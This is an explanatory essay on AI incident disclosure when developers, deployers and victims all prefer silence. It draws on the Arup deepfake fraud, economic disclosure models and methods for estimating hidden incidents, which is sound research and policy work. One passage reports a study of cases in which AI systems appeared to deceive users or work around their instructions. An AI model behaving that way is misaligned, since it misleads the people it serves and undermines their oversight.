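# Incident disclosure when every party involved prefers to stay silent

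## What a jointly concealed incident is

Incident disclosure means making a technology's failures and misuses known, so that other users can guard against them and regulators can see how common they are. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have practised it for decades, but it is still new in artificial intelligence (AI). Most disclosure arrangements rely on somebody involved wanting to speak, but the organisation that built a system, the organisation that used it and the person it harmed may all prefer to keep an incident quiet. A fraud at the British engineering firm Arup in January 2024 comes close to such a case, and enough has since become public to show how this kind of silence works.

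### The fraud at Arup

In mid-January 2024 an employee in the finance department of Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video conference and saw what looked like familiar colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people's faces and voices. Over about a week the employee sent HK$200 million, roughly US$25.6 million, to five bank accounts in 15 transfers, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. The fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance from public recordings. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to legislators from June 2024, reports that the false officer gave an instruction, ended the meeting on a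 pretext and sent the remaining orders by instant message. The employee discovered the fraud only after speaking to head office.

The police received a report on 29 January (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024) and described the case to journalists on 4 February. They wanted to warn people that a meeting full of recognisable faces could be fake (RTHK, 2024), but they gave no details of the company or its staff. On 17 May, the *Financial Times* named the company as Arup, and Arup confirmed it (Dezeen, *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*).

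Quite a few people could have named the firm earlier, but none did so in public for more than three months. The employee, head office and the police knew. According to The Standard, the fraudsters had told other staff to attend the meeting too, so some colleagues probably knew or guessed. The banks that held the five accounts must have heard once anyone tried to trace the money.

We mostly have to infer their motives. An employee who has sent away HK$200 million has little reason to want publicity. A firm that designs stadiums and stations depends on its clients' confidence, and when Arup did speak, its spokesperson told Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, that the fraud had not affected its finances or operations or compromised its internal systems. Police depend on victims coming forward, and naming one may discourage others. Arup's own stated reason for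 saying little was that the investigation was still open. That may well explain the missing details, but it explains the missing name less well, because Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, later discussed the fraud at length in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025). The investigation was still open even in late 2025, according to the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis*.

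Arup is a mild case. The firm went to the police within weeks, and Greig has since argued that companies should be more open about such attacks. Nobody can study a case where the firm absorbed the loss and told no one, so the known examples lean towards incidents that somebody was at least partly willing to reveal.

### The event and the parties

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or could have, through failure or misuse. This definition follows *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which counts both harm events and near misses. A flaw that has never been triggered is not yet an incident. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses a narrower definition, in which only actual harm makes an incident and a potential danger is a "hazard". The wider definition is better suited to studying concealment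 because near misses, which leave no injured person, are the easiest events to conceal.

The *developer* is the organisation that built the AI system. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. The *affected party* is the person or organisation that the incident harmed. Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and the software places a patient with internal bleeding at the back of the queue. The software company is the developer, the hospital is the deployer, and the patient is the affected party.

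Misuse changes who fills these roles. At Arup, the deployers were the fraudsters, who had obvious reasons to keep quiet, and Arup was the affected party. The developer role was largely unfilled. After the fraud, Greig made a rough deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with open-source software, which anyone may copy and alter. Such software may have no single maker who would learn of a fraud or answer for it.

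### Notice, report and disclosure

When people say an incident "came out," they can mean any of three things. *Notice* is telling the affected party. A *report* goes to an authority, usually in confidence. *Disclosure* is telling the public.

An arrangement can achieve one of these and miss the others. If the hospital tells its patient what the software did, apologises and pays, the patient has had notice, but the health regulator and the next hospital to buy the software know nothing. Conversely, the EU's AI Act requires certain companies to report serious incidents to authorities, but *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has a mandate to pool those reports or share them with the public. A newspaper can also publish a story about a failure that no one reported to an authority.

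An incident can be partly disclosed. In February 2024 the Hong Kong police disclosed the method of the fraud but withheld the victim's identity. The method is more useful to a finance clerk at another company, while the name matters to clients who want to know how the firm guards its money, or to a journalist who wants to test the official account. This matches Wei and Heim's distinction between systems built for learning and systems built for accountability. In their review of nine American industries, systems that serve both goals are rare because the goals require opposite designs. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them for it. Anyone designing a disclosure arrangement has to decide early who needs to know what, since demanding full public disclosure can prevent confidential reports that people would otherwise have made.

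### Joint and one-sided concealment

In most hidden incidents, one party conceals what happened and another wants to disclose it. For example, families who believe a chatbot contributed to a relative's suicide have sued the companies behind such systems for wrongful death, and they want the facts made public. Legal systems have long experience with this kind of one-sided concealment.

*Joint concealment* is silence that the developer, deployer and affected party each prefer out of self-interest, whether or not they have agreed to it or even spoken to one another. A useful test is whether any of them would speak if no contract or law prevented it. If one would, the concealment is one-sided, and the task is to remove whatever holds that party back.

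Money can turn one-sided concealment into joint concealment. An injured patient may at first press a complaint, then accept a settlement that includes a *nondisclosure agreement*, a contract that forbids a person to speak about specified matters. The patient then also has something to lose by talking.

The usual ways of exposing wrongdoing depend on someone choosing to come forward. A regulator's complaints office opens a file when somebody writes in. A court can force a company to hand over internal documents, but only after a plaintiff has filed a lawsuit. Public collections of AI incidents draw on media coverage and so miss whatever nobody reported, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 recorded incidents, acknowledges about its own data. The reporters, in turn, often heard from a complainant or read a court filing. When all the parties to an incident prefer silence, none of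 these processes starts, however well designed it is.

Adding reporting channels helps with a jointly concealed incident only if a new channel reaches someone who knows about the incident and doesn't share the interest in hiding it. In the Arup case, that might be a colleague who had declined to join the call, or a compliance officer at one of the receiving banks. Wei and Heim recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people, and cite as evidence an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation authority's reporting systems, through one main channel and at least ten smaller ones. But pilots, airlines and airports have little reason to hide these collisions, so each additional channel catches reports that people were ready to make.

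The incident can still come to light in a few other ways. Someone uninvolved may detect it without the parties' consent (*third-party monitoring*). A *whistleblower*, meaning an insider, may tell an authority or the public what the organisation keeps quiet. The state can also change the incentive to stay silent. It can offer *leniency*, a reduced penalty for a wrongdoer who reports, often only for the first to do so, or a *safe harbour*, a rule that shields a person from penalty or lawsuit if they meet stated conditions. It can also require disclosure and punish those who don't comply.

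Staying silent about an incident also differs from failing to recognise it. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) gathered cases from the social network X in which AI systems appeared to deceive their users or work around their instructions, and it gives two reasons why such a collection is incomplete. Professional developers may be unable to share what they saw because their work is confidential, and less expert users may not realise that they saw anything worth sharing. A reward for disclosure could persuade only the first group.

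### What the silence costs

The most direct loss is that other users suffer the same failure. On 20 May 2024, three days after the press named Arup, someone posing as a chief financial officer messaged an employee of another multinational in Hong Kong. After a video conference lasting nearly 30 minutes, the employee transferred almost HK$4 million. The Hong Kong government described this second fraud in its reply to legislators without naming either firm. The South China Morning Post covered both cases but named only Arup.

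This example also shows the limits of disclosure, because the police had publicly explained the trick more than three months earlier and it still worked again. In November 2026 the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an indictment over a much larger scheme of the same type ("super intelligence" is the department's term for AI). The accused allegedly targeted thousands of companies and took about $129 million. Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026) reports that they would pose as a company's chief executive, then as an outside lawyer, and that one of them kept a script urging victims not to discuss the matter with colleagues (the headline figure is in Australian dollars). This happened between 2024 and 2026, while the Arup story was public. Disclosure gives other users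 a chance to protect themselves, but many will not take it. Here too, press accounts describe the victims by type and place, such as a hospital system in Missouri that lost $4.8 million and a British financial technology company that lost $11.6 million.

A second loss falls on regulators, who misjudge how often a failure happens. Mengesha and colleagues observe that a raw count of incidents mixes three quantities: how widely people use a system, how often each use does harm, and how readily people report. One can write this as a product:

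recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × chance that an incident enters the record

If use doubles while the chance of recording an incident halves, the count stays flat even though the harm has doubled. The chance of recording equals one minus the *hidden share*, the fraction of incidents that never reaches any outside record. Mengesha and colleagues suggest comparing trends instead of totals, since a constant bias cancels out when two years are compared. That is sensible, but the bias from joint concealment can change over time. One expensive lawsuit might persuade a whole industry to settle quietly, and the trend would then show a false improvement.

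Hong Kong's official count of deepfake frauds may be a poor guide to how often they happen. The police began counting these cases separately in 2023 and had recorded three by the end of May 2024, one of which they uncovered through their own investigation. The legislator whose question prompted these figures had cited a study that reportedly found ten times as many deepfake scams in the first quarter of 2024 as in the same quarter of 2023. The police and the study may be counting different things, such as attempts and completed thefts, and a legislator cannot tell which is more accurate. The government again gave a total of three for the whole of 2024, alongside 9,204 cases of telephone deception. Greig thinks such frauds are more common than many people realise, though this is an informed impression rather than a measurement.

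The parties to a joint concealment know what happened and have chosen to stay silent, but the people still at risk had no say in that choice. The next emergency patient ranked by the hospital's software does not know that the software has already failed once, and neither does a patient in another city whose hospital bought the same product.

### Where to look for evidence

AI has a short history of incidents, and jointly concealed ones are by nature the hardest to study, so much of the evidence has to come from older fields. Arms control is the purest case. Governments have hidden nuclear accidents and weapons programmes from treaty partners and from their own citizens, who could not safely complain, and other states learned to detect them from a distance without permission. But a reactor accident releases material that drifts across borders, whereas a bad software recommendation leaves traces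 mainly in logs that the developer and deployer control. Security breaches resemble the Arup case more closely, because the company that loses its customers' data is both a victim and a possible culprit. Many legislatures already require such companies to give notice, so the effects of a duty to disclose can be studied. Whether someone obtained the data is a fairly definite fact, however, while whether an AI system failed or a person used it carelessly is often open to argument, which lets the parties decide that there was nothing to report. Medicine has the longest experience with telling injured people the truth, and hospitals have tried apology and compensation on a large scale. Concealment in medicine is more often one-sided, since most patients would want to know. A fault in a widely sold model can also recur in every hospital that runs it, whereas a surgeon's slip injures one patient.

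## Working out why each party stays silent

Economists argue that silence about a bad product should not last, even if no law forbids it. The argument fails for most AI incidents, but it is a good place to start because a designer can try to restore the conditions it depends on.

### Why silence should unravel

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box, and buyers know that the seller knows. The seller may say as little as they like but may not lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards.

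Suppose a seller labels a box "at least six apples." A seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven, so buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best by stating the exact number. This holds even though Grossman assumed that the seller would never meet these buyers again, which makes silence more attractive.

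*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify it. A salesman can always get what his product is worth by revealing everything, so none would accept less by being vague. But buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so vague salesmen as a group can't get more than their products are worth. Since none of them gets less, none of them can get more either.

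Economists use the term "unravelling" for a process in which the firm with the least to hide discloses first, which makes the remaining silent firms look worse, so the next one discloses, and so on. If unravelling worked for triage software, a developer that knew of two failures would publish them to keep hospitals from suspecting ten. Hospitals would treat any developer that published no failure record as if it were the worst on the market.

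### Why it fails for incidents

Milgrom pointed out that the model's weakness is its assumption that buyers can verify both each reported fact and the statement "I have reported everything I know." A hospital can check a failure that a developer admits to, but it can't check that there were no others.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, built a theory of corporate silence on this gap. In *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, Dye (2015) restates the theory's premise that outsiders can't distinguish a seller who is hiding bad news from one who has received no news, and that the seller without news can't prove they have none. Buyers therefore offer a silent seller a middling price, and a seller whose news is worse than that price implies does better by staying silent.

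The 2015 model makes it possible to calculate how much stays hidden. Let k be the chance that the seller has private information, and let the possible news follow a bell curve. The seller withholds everything below a cutoff x, measured in standard deviations from the average, where x solves

x(1 − k + kΦ(x)) + kφ(x) = 0

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ is the share of the curve that lies below x. This is Dye's equation with the penalties set to zero. If sellers have information 90% of the time, those who have it withhold the worst 18% of it. At 50% they withhold the worst 39%, and at 10% they withhold the worst 48%, which is nearly everything below average. As k approaches 100%, the withheld share shrinks towards zero, which is Grossman's result.

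AI incidents are at the low end of this range. Most hospitals have no serious software failure in most months, and when one happens the staff may not recognise it. A hospital that hides a failure therefore looks the same as one that had none.

Firms can also hide how long they have been collecting data. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) discusses traders who can hide early losses by pretending that their record began later than it did. A developer could do the same with a trial of its triage software by counting only the months after the worst errors.

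Silence can become harder to keep up even if outsiders don't learn what happened. Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. A public register of when hospitals opened reviews of their software might therefore encourage disclosure even if it contained no findings.

Disclosure also has costs, such as legal fees and lost customers. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, combine this explanation with Dye's by giving each firm a private cost of disclosing, which is infinite for a firm that has nothing to disclose. When they fitted the model to company managers' earnings forecasts, they estimated that the cost was high on average and varied widely between firms. So two hospitals with the same incident may behave differently, and an outsider can't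 infer from silence how severe an incident was. *Random Disclosure Costs* also shows that a cost doesn't always prevent unravelling, because if very bad outcomes are common enough, silence makes a firm look so bad that it will bear the cost of disclosing.

### Buying the silence of those who know

Hospitals see when the software they use fails and could tell the regulator, but the developer may be able to give them a reason to stay silent. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) studies organisations in which one party supervises another on behalf of somebody higher up, and argues that coalitions between members can greatly reduce both supervision and the flow of information upwards. If the supervised party loses more from a report than the supervisor gains by making one, the two can agree to suppress it and share the difference. Instead of cash, a developer can offer a hospital a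 cheaper renewal or free engineering support. The regulator has to make reporting worth more to the hospital than the developer's best offer to get the report.

The affected party can sell its silence too. *Hush money* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) uses the example of a chemical leak at a Xerox plant in New York State. Xerox told local residents about the leak and assured them that it posed no long-term health risk. Two families later sued, saying that discharges from the plant had made them ill. In 1988 Xerox paid them about $4.75 million without admitting liability. The judge sealed the records and forbade the families and their lawyers to discuss the matter, so the public knew about the leak but not about the evidence that it had hurt anyone.

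In one model, a defendant has harmed one person who knows it and perhaps a second who doesn't. A trial would alert the second person, an open settlement might, and a confidential settlement is least likely to. Suppose a second lawsuit would cost the defendant 10 million, and the chance of one is 40% after an open settlement and 10% after a confidential one. Confidentiality then saves the defendant an expected (0.4 − 0.1) × 10 = 3 million, and the first plaintiff can demand up to that much for it. In effect, the money comes from the second victim, who may never learn that they have a claim.

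Daughety and Reinganum don't conclude that courts should ban confidential settlements. Allowing them helps more cases settle under most of the conditions they consider, and plaintiffs as a group can come out ahead. But their analysis leaves out continuing danger and assumes that the defendant's degree of fault in one case reveals little about the next. Neither simplification suits a triage model, which stays in use after the settlement and can repeat one fault in many hospitals. Their later paper *Secrecy and Safety* (2003) does address safety, and it found that a firm that relies on confidential settlements makes less safe products on average than one committed to openness.

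### When silence pays

A simple rule brings these motives together. Let D be what a party loses by disclosing now, C what it loses in total if it conceals the incident and somebody exposes it later, and p the chance of exposure. Disclosure costs D for certain, while silence costs p × C on average, so silence pays while

p < D/C

C is usually larger than D because it includes the original embarrassment plus the penalties and anger that concealment provokes. If D is as large as C, a party does better by staying silent unless exposure is certain.

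Suppose the patient with internal bleeding died after the hospital's software put them at the back of the queue. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Party | Loss from disclosing now (D) | Loss if exposed later (C) | Silence pays while p is below | Average cost of silence if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10 | 25 | 0.40 | 5.0 |
| Hospital | 4 | 12 | 0.33 | 2.4 |

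The family values speaking publicly at 0.2, and the firms offer it 0.5 for confidentiality, so it gains 0.3 by signing. If the chance of exposure is 0.2, all three parties prefer silence and the concealment is joint. The family could probably have asked for much more, because the developer and the hospital together lose 14 by disclosing now and 7.4 by staying silent, a difference of 6.6.

The hospital has the lower threshold, but side payments can keep it silent after the probability of exposure passes that threshold. Suppose p rises to 0.36. Silence now costs the hospital 4.32 on average, which is 0.32 more than disclosure, but it still saves the developer 1. The developer can pay the family its 0.5, give the hospital a discount worth 0.4 and still gain 0.1 overall. If the two firms act as one, they lose 14 by disclosing and 37 if exposed, so they stay silent until p reaches about 0.38,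 or 0.365 after paying the family. This is an example of Tirole's coalition, so a regulator can't rely on finding the party with the weakest motive for silence.

These calculations leave out harm to future patients. Even if the same fault were going to cause another 30 million of harm, neither firm's threshold would change unless the firm expected to pay for some of it.

The rule also treats an organisation as one person. The manager who chose the software may lose a job if the hospital discloses now, but may have moved elsewhere by the time anyone finds out. For that manager, D can exceed C even when it doesn't for the hospital, and the manager may decide what the board hears. People also misjudge p, and someone who wants to stay silent has a motive to underestimate it.

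A designer can change three quantities in the rule. Outside detection and protection for insiders raise p. Leniency lowers D for a party that comes forward. Penalties for concealment raise C. If a fine raised the developer's C from 25 to 50, its threshold would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

Penalties can backfire, though, depending on who receives the money. In Dye's 2015 model, a seller caught withholding information pays damages to the buyers in proportion to what they overpaid. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a silent seller's product, and the higher price makes silence more attractive. When sellers have information half the time, expected damages equal to half the overpayment raise the withheld share from 39% to 44%. The result holds only while the expected damages are smaller than the overpayment, so that hiding bad news remains profitable. A hospital that expects to win damages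 from its supplier may likewise worry less about what the supplier leaves out than it would if the supplier paid a fine to the state instead.

### How long insiders keep a secret

The chance of exposure depends partly on how many people know. Suppose 40 people at the developer and the hospital know about the triage failure, and each has a 1% chance of speaking out in any year, independently of the rest. The chance that all 40 stay quiet for a year is 0.99 to the 40th power, or 67%, so the chance of exposure is 33%. Over three years, the chance of exposure is 70%.

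The choice therefore depends heavily on how far ahead the parties look. The one-year figure is just below the hospital's threshold and well below the developer's, while the three-year figure is far above both. An executive who thinks only about this year's results will stay silent, but one who expects to be in charge in three years has good reason to disclose. This is also why organisations limit who knows. If 13 people know instead of 40, the three-year figure falls to 32%, and both firms are again better off staying silent.

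This kind of model comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which estimates how long large conspiracies could survive if they were real. Grimes estimated the model's parameters from known scandals. The later *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) restates the mathematics, treating the yearly chance that somebody speaks as a continuous rate. In the triage example, this would give a 28% chance that somebody has spoken after one year and a 63% chance after three.

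The larger problem is estimating the chance that someone speaks. Known scandals are the ones that leaked, so an estimate based on them is probably too high. The 1% in the triage example is invented, and the result is very sensitive to it. At 0.1% a year, the three-year chance of exposure falls from 70% to 11%, and silence becomes the better choice for both firms.

Insiders probably don't decide independently, either. Colleagues share a boss, a lawyer and often a nondisclosure agreement, so whatever keeps one quiet tends to keep the others quiet. Suppose that in half of all organisations each insider has a 2% yearly chance of speaking, while nobody in the other half ever would. The average is still 1%, but the three-year chance of exposure drops to 46%. Once one person has spoken, others may follow, which makes the story more credible but doesn't make the first leak more likely.

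Grimes also assumes that the chance of speaking stays the same over time and that one leak is enough to expose the secret. People may be more likely to talk after they change jobs or quarrel with a manager, and less likely once the matter seems old. A nurse who tells a reporter that the software failed may have no documents to prove it. The developer can blame the hospital's staff, and the story may go no further. So p should be the chance that someone speaks multiplied by the chance that people believe them, and the leak calculation gives only the first.

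### Each party watches the others

Besides being exposed by insiders, the hospital and the developer may report each other, so each firm's p depends on what it expects the other to do.

Suppose the chance of exposure from everyone else is 0.2, and let s be the chance that the other firm reports. A silent firm escapes only if neither happens, so

p = 1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.8s

The same incident can end with both firms reporting or both staying silent, depending on what each expects the other to do. If each is sure that the other will stay silent, s is 0 and p is 0.2, which is below both thresholds, so neither reports and both expectations are correct. If each is sure that the other will report, p is 1. Silence would then cost the developer 25, compared with 10 for reporting, and the hospital 12, compared with 4, so both report and both expectations are again correct.

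There is a tipping point between the two. The developer should report once it puts the chance of a report from the hospital above 25%, and the hospital should report once it puts the developer's chance above about 17%. An arrangement therefore only has to make each party doubt the other's silence enough, rather than make reporting certain, and after that the reports can reinforce each other. A confidentiality clause in the original software contract is so useful to both firms because it reassures each of them, before anything has gone wrong, that the other will stay silent.

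The tipping effect depends on whether parties lose something by concealing or by disclosing. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that under some conditions, one party's disclosure encourages another's when concealing carries the loss. When disclosing carries the loss, one party's disclosure discourages the other's, and the audience can end up worse off with more potential informants. In the triage example, the developer and the hospital fear being caught, so each has a reason to report if the other might. But suppose five hospitals have noticed the same fault, face no penalty for silence and would each have to pay lawyers to prepare a report. Each may wait for another to do it. A designer who wants reports to spread has to attach a real penalty to concealment as well as make reporting cheap.

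### Defensible reasons for silence

Silence sometimes protects someone other than the party keeping it. A disclosure arrangement that ignores this reason for silence will do harm, but accepting it without question will give any party that wants to hide an incident an excuse.

Patient privacy can be a reason for silence, because an account of the triage failure may reveal that someone came to the emergency department drunk, pregnant or after a suicide attempt. Daughety and Reinganum list the protection of highly personal information among supporters' arguments for sealed settlements. Privacy usually justifies withholding the patient's name and identifying details, which in a small town may include the date and the diagnosis, but it rarely justifies withholding the name of the software or the kind of error it made. Because the privacy belongs to the patient, a hospital that cites it while the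 family is asking to speak is probably protecting itself.

One reason to stay silent is that people could exploit a flaw that has not been fixed. Suppose the software moves patients to the front of the queue whenever they use a certain phrase. If the hospital publishes the phrase, people with sprained ankles will use it and sicker patients will wait longer. It makes sense to keep the phrase secret until the developer has fixed the software, while privately warning other hospitals to check the rankings by hand. This reason would not justify hiding the original failure, because nobody can exploit the knowledge that the software underrates internal bleeding. Secrecy also protects less as more people discover the flaw themselves.

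A party may stay silent because an investigation is unfinished. Early accounts are often wrong, and a hospital that blames the software in the first week may later find that a nurse entered the wrong blood pressure. If a crime is involved, publicity can warn the suspects. But an investigation rarely requires complete silence. The Hong Kong police explained how the Arup fraud worked when their inquiry had barely begun.

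An end date is one of the best ways to tell a reason for silence from an excuse. A calendar date is safer than an event such as the repair of a flaw or the close of an investigation, because the party that wants silence may control when that event happens. The Arup investigation, for example, was still open almost two years after the fraud. Some faults in AI models may be impossible to repair, so waiting for a fix could mean never disclosing them. The developer might instead have 90 days to fix the flaw, after which the hospital publishes what it knows unless an independent body agrees to one extension and gives its reasons. Privacy is the exception, because a patient's medical history is still private after 90 days. The test for a privacy claim is whether the hospital withholds only what would identify the patient.

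It also helps to ask who has already been told. All three reasons are mainly arguments against telling the public. They seldom justify keeping the incident from a regulator who can hold it in confidence, and almost never from the injured patient or the family. A hospital that has told both and asks for three months before publication is behaving very differently from one that has told nobody and raises privacy concerns only when a journalist calls.

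A confidential report also restores part of what the unravelling argument needs, because the regulator now knows there is something to disclose, which Dye's outsiders can't know. If the hospital then refuses to name a date or explain what it is leaving out, the regulator can assume the worst, as Grossman's buyers do with an unlabelled box.

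## Estimating how many incidents stay hidden

Nobody can count hidden incidents directly, but researchers in medicine, finance and computer security have found indirect ways to estimate their number. These estimates change how one should read any official count. If hospitals report 50 software failures a year, the true number is about 56 if 10% of failures are hidden, and 500 if 90% are.

### Reading the records

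The most direct method is to read the underlying records instead of relying on what people reported. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) tried three ways of finding injuries from medical care in the same 795 patients, chosen at random from adults who had stayed in three large American hospitals in October 2004. All three hospitals had invested heavily in patient safety, so they should have been better than most at noticing harm.

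One way was to count the injuries that staff had reported voluntarily. Another was to screen discharge codes by computer, using government measures called Patient Safety Indicators. The last was the Global Trigger Tool, in which nurses or pharmacists read patients' charts after discharge and look for "triggers", clues such as an antidote or an order to stop a drug. When they find one, they check whether care harmed the patient, and a physician has to sign off on the result.

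The methods found 393 injuries in total. Chart reviewers found 354, the computer screen found 35, and staff had reported four. At one hospital, a separate team led by a physician reviewed all the records on the same patients. The trigger tool had identified 95% of the patients who, in that team's view, had suffered an injury, while voluntary reports had identified none. Similarly, *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, who concluded that voluntary reports capture about 4% of what trigger-based review finds.

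The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has done this nationally for Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) and *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), its reviewers looked for injuries in the charts of a random sample of patients. The office then asked each hospital whether its systems had captured the injuries. In the 2025 study, the office could not tell in 16% of cases whether they had, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

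| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| When the patients left hospital | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Injuries that reviewers found | 302 | 299 |
| Injuries that hospitals answered about | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Missed | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |
| Systems that counted | Incident reporting only | Incident reporting and other surveillance |

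The missed shares of 86% in the earlier study and 49% in the later one aren't comparable, because the later study also counted injuries as captured if they were flagged by surveillance, such as hospitals' own chart reviews and real-time patient monitoring. Surveillance flagged most of the captured injuries. If hospitals also missed the unclear cases, the later figure is 65%.

Even captured injuries rarely became known outside the hospital. In *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), HHS OIG found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured injuries. Hospitals reported five of those and volunteered another seven. Outside bodies therefore heard about 12 of the 266 injuries, so about 95% stayed hidden. This count excludes legally protected reports to patient safety organisations. One unreported case was a death that the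 reviewing physician attributed to a five-day delay in surgery.

Most of these incidents seem to have gone unreported because staff didn't recognise them as incidents, not because anyone decided to hide them. In the 2012 study, hospital administrators thought that staff had not seen 62% of the injuries as something to report. Staff had reported every patient fall, a common focus of safety campaigns, but only one of 17 injuries involving catheters. Severity made little difference, and staff had reported two of the 18 injuries that led to death or permanent disability. But these explanations came from the hospitals, and a hospital that had hidden an injury on purpose would have reason to call it an oversight.

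A regulator could use the same method on the triage software by sampling emergency visits at random. A good trigger might be a patient whom the software ranked as low priority but who needed intensive care within six hours. But reviewers can't find harm that nobody wrote down, and a nurse may record a patient's priority without noting that software set it. Reviewers also disagree with one another. In the Estonian study, their average agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. A hospital with something to hide won't volunteer its charts, so the regulator needs a legal right to see them.

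### A shock that forces scrutiny

Occasionally, an event exposes one group of companies to much closer scrutiny than the rest. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, including the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also looked for them.

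Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the new scrutiny could not have deterred them. They assumed that fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies. If, for example, fraud came to light at 6% of Andersen's former clients and 2% of other companies, then at least 6% of the other companies also committed fraud, and normal scrutiny caught at most a third of it. It may have caught less, because even the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds.

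Their best estimate of the detected share is also a third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%, so roughly two-thirds or more of frauds stayed hidden. The detected share depends on what one counts. It was 29% for frauds that auditors exposed, 34% for accounts that companies later had to correct, 47% for alleged securities fraud in general and 52% for cases in which the US securities regulator took action. A 2014 draft of the paper put the detected share at a quarter.

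The estimate depends on the two groups being alike. If Andersen's clients were more dishonest, part of the gap reflects more fraud rather than more detection, and the hidden share is smaller than estimated. Dyck and colleagues respond by citing earlier studies, which found that Andersen's clients were no more likely to have to correct their accounts than similar companies. It is harder to rule out that lawyers, suspicious of Andersen's former clients, sued them over conduct they would have ignored elsewhere. All the frauds in the study are alleged, because the companies settled before any verdict.

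Something similar could happen in AI if a maker of triage software went bankrupt and its hospitals had to switch to a competitor. The new supplier would gain from finding its predecessor's failures, and a researcher could compare those hospitals with ones that had kept their supplier. A regulator with the power to inspect can choose hospitals at random for close inspection without waiting for a bankruptcy. Random selection also removes most of the doubt about whether the inspected hospitals were like the rest.

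### Inference from share prices

Share prices partly reflect what investors suspect. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks they withheld but outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack came to light, compared with about 0.7% for a disclosed one. This fits Dye's theory that companies hold back the worst news. From the difference, Amir and his colleagues estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors already see about a 40% chance that one has happened.

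The reasoning depends on share prices falling as soon as investors become suspicious. If an attack would reduce a company's value by 5% and investors already think it 40% likely, the price has already dropped by 2%, and confirmation costs the company only the remaining 3%. If investors suspect nothing, the news costs the full 5%. A company therefore gains less from silence as suspicion grows.

This method is more useful for studying when companies disclose, and which attacks they withhold, than for estimating how many attacks occur, because its sample of withheld attacks includes only those that somebody eventually discovered. Investors may also have been punishing the cover-up, which would account for some of the 3.6% and mean that the withheld attacks were less severe than the price drop suggests. The method is harder to apply to AI incidents because many developers and deployers have no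 share price. Even when they do, an incident that changes one patient's place in a queue is unlikely to affect the value of a large software company.

### Overlap between independent searches

Imagine that two teams look for AI incidents in the same group of hospitals without consulting each other. The first finds 18, the second finds 15, and six appear on both lists, so together they know of 18 + 15 − 6 = 27. The second list can serve as a test of the first team, which found six of its 15 incidents, or 40%. If the first team also found 40% of all incidents, then its 18 are 40% of the total:

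18 × 15 / 6 = 45

That leaves 18 incidents that neither team found. Biologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to count fish. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next.

The estimate is rough because the lists are so short. It would rise to 54 if they shared one fewer incident and fall to 39 if they shared one more. A standard approximation gives a 95% range from the 27 known incidents to about 60.

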